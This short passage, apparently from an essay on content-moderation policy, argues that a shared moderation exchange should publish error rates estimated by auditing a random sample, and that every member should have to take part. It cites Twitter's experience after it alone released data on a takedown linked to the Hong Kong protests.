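Publishing error rates poses little safety risk, provided the figures don't reveal which company is easiest to deceive. Successful appeals are a poor measure of errors, because many people never appeal. An outside reviewer could instead check a random sample of entries. If 8 out of 400 were wrong, the error rate for the whole list would probably be between 1% and 4%. The exchange would have to require every member to take part, so that criticism doesn't fall mainly on the companies that disclose their mistakes. When platforms removed accounts linked to a Chinese campaign against the Hong Kong protests, only Twitter released its data, and Douek notes that Twitter then took most of the criticism for accounts removed by mistake.
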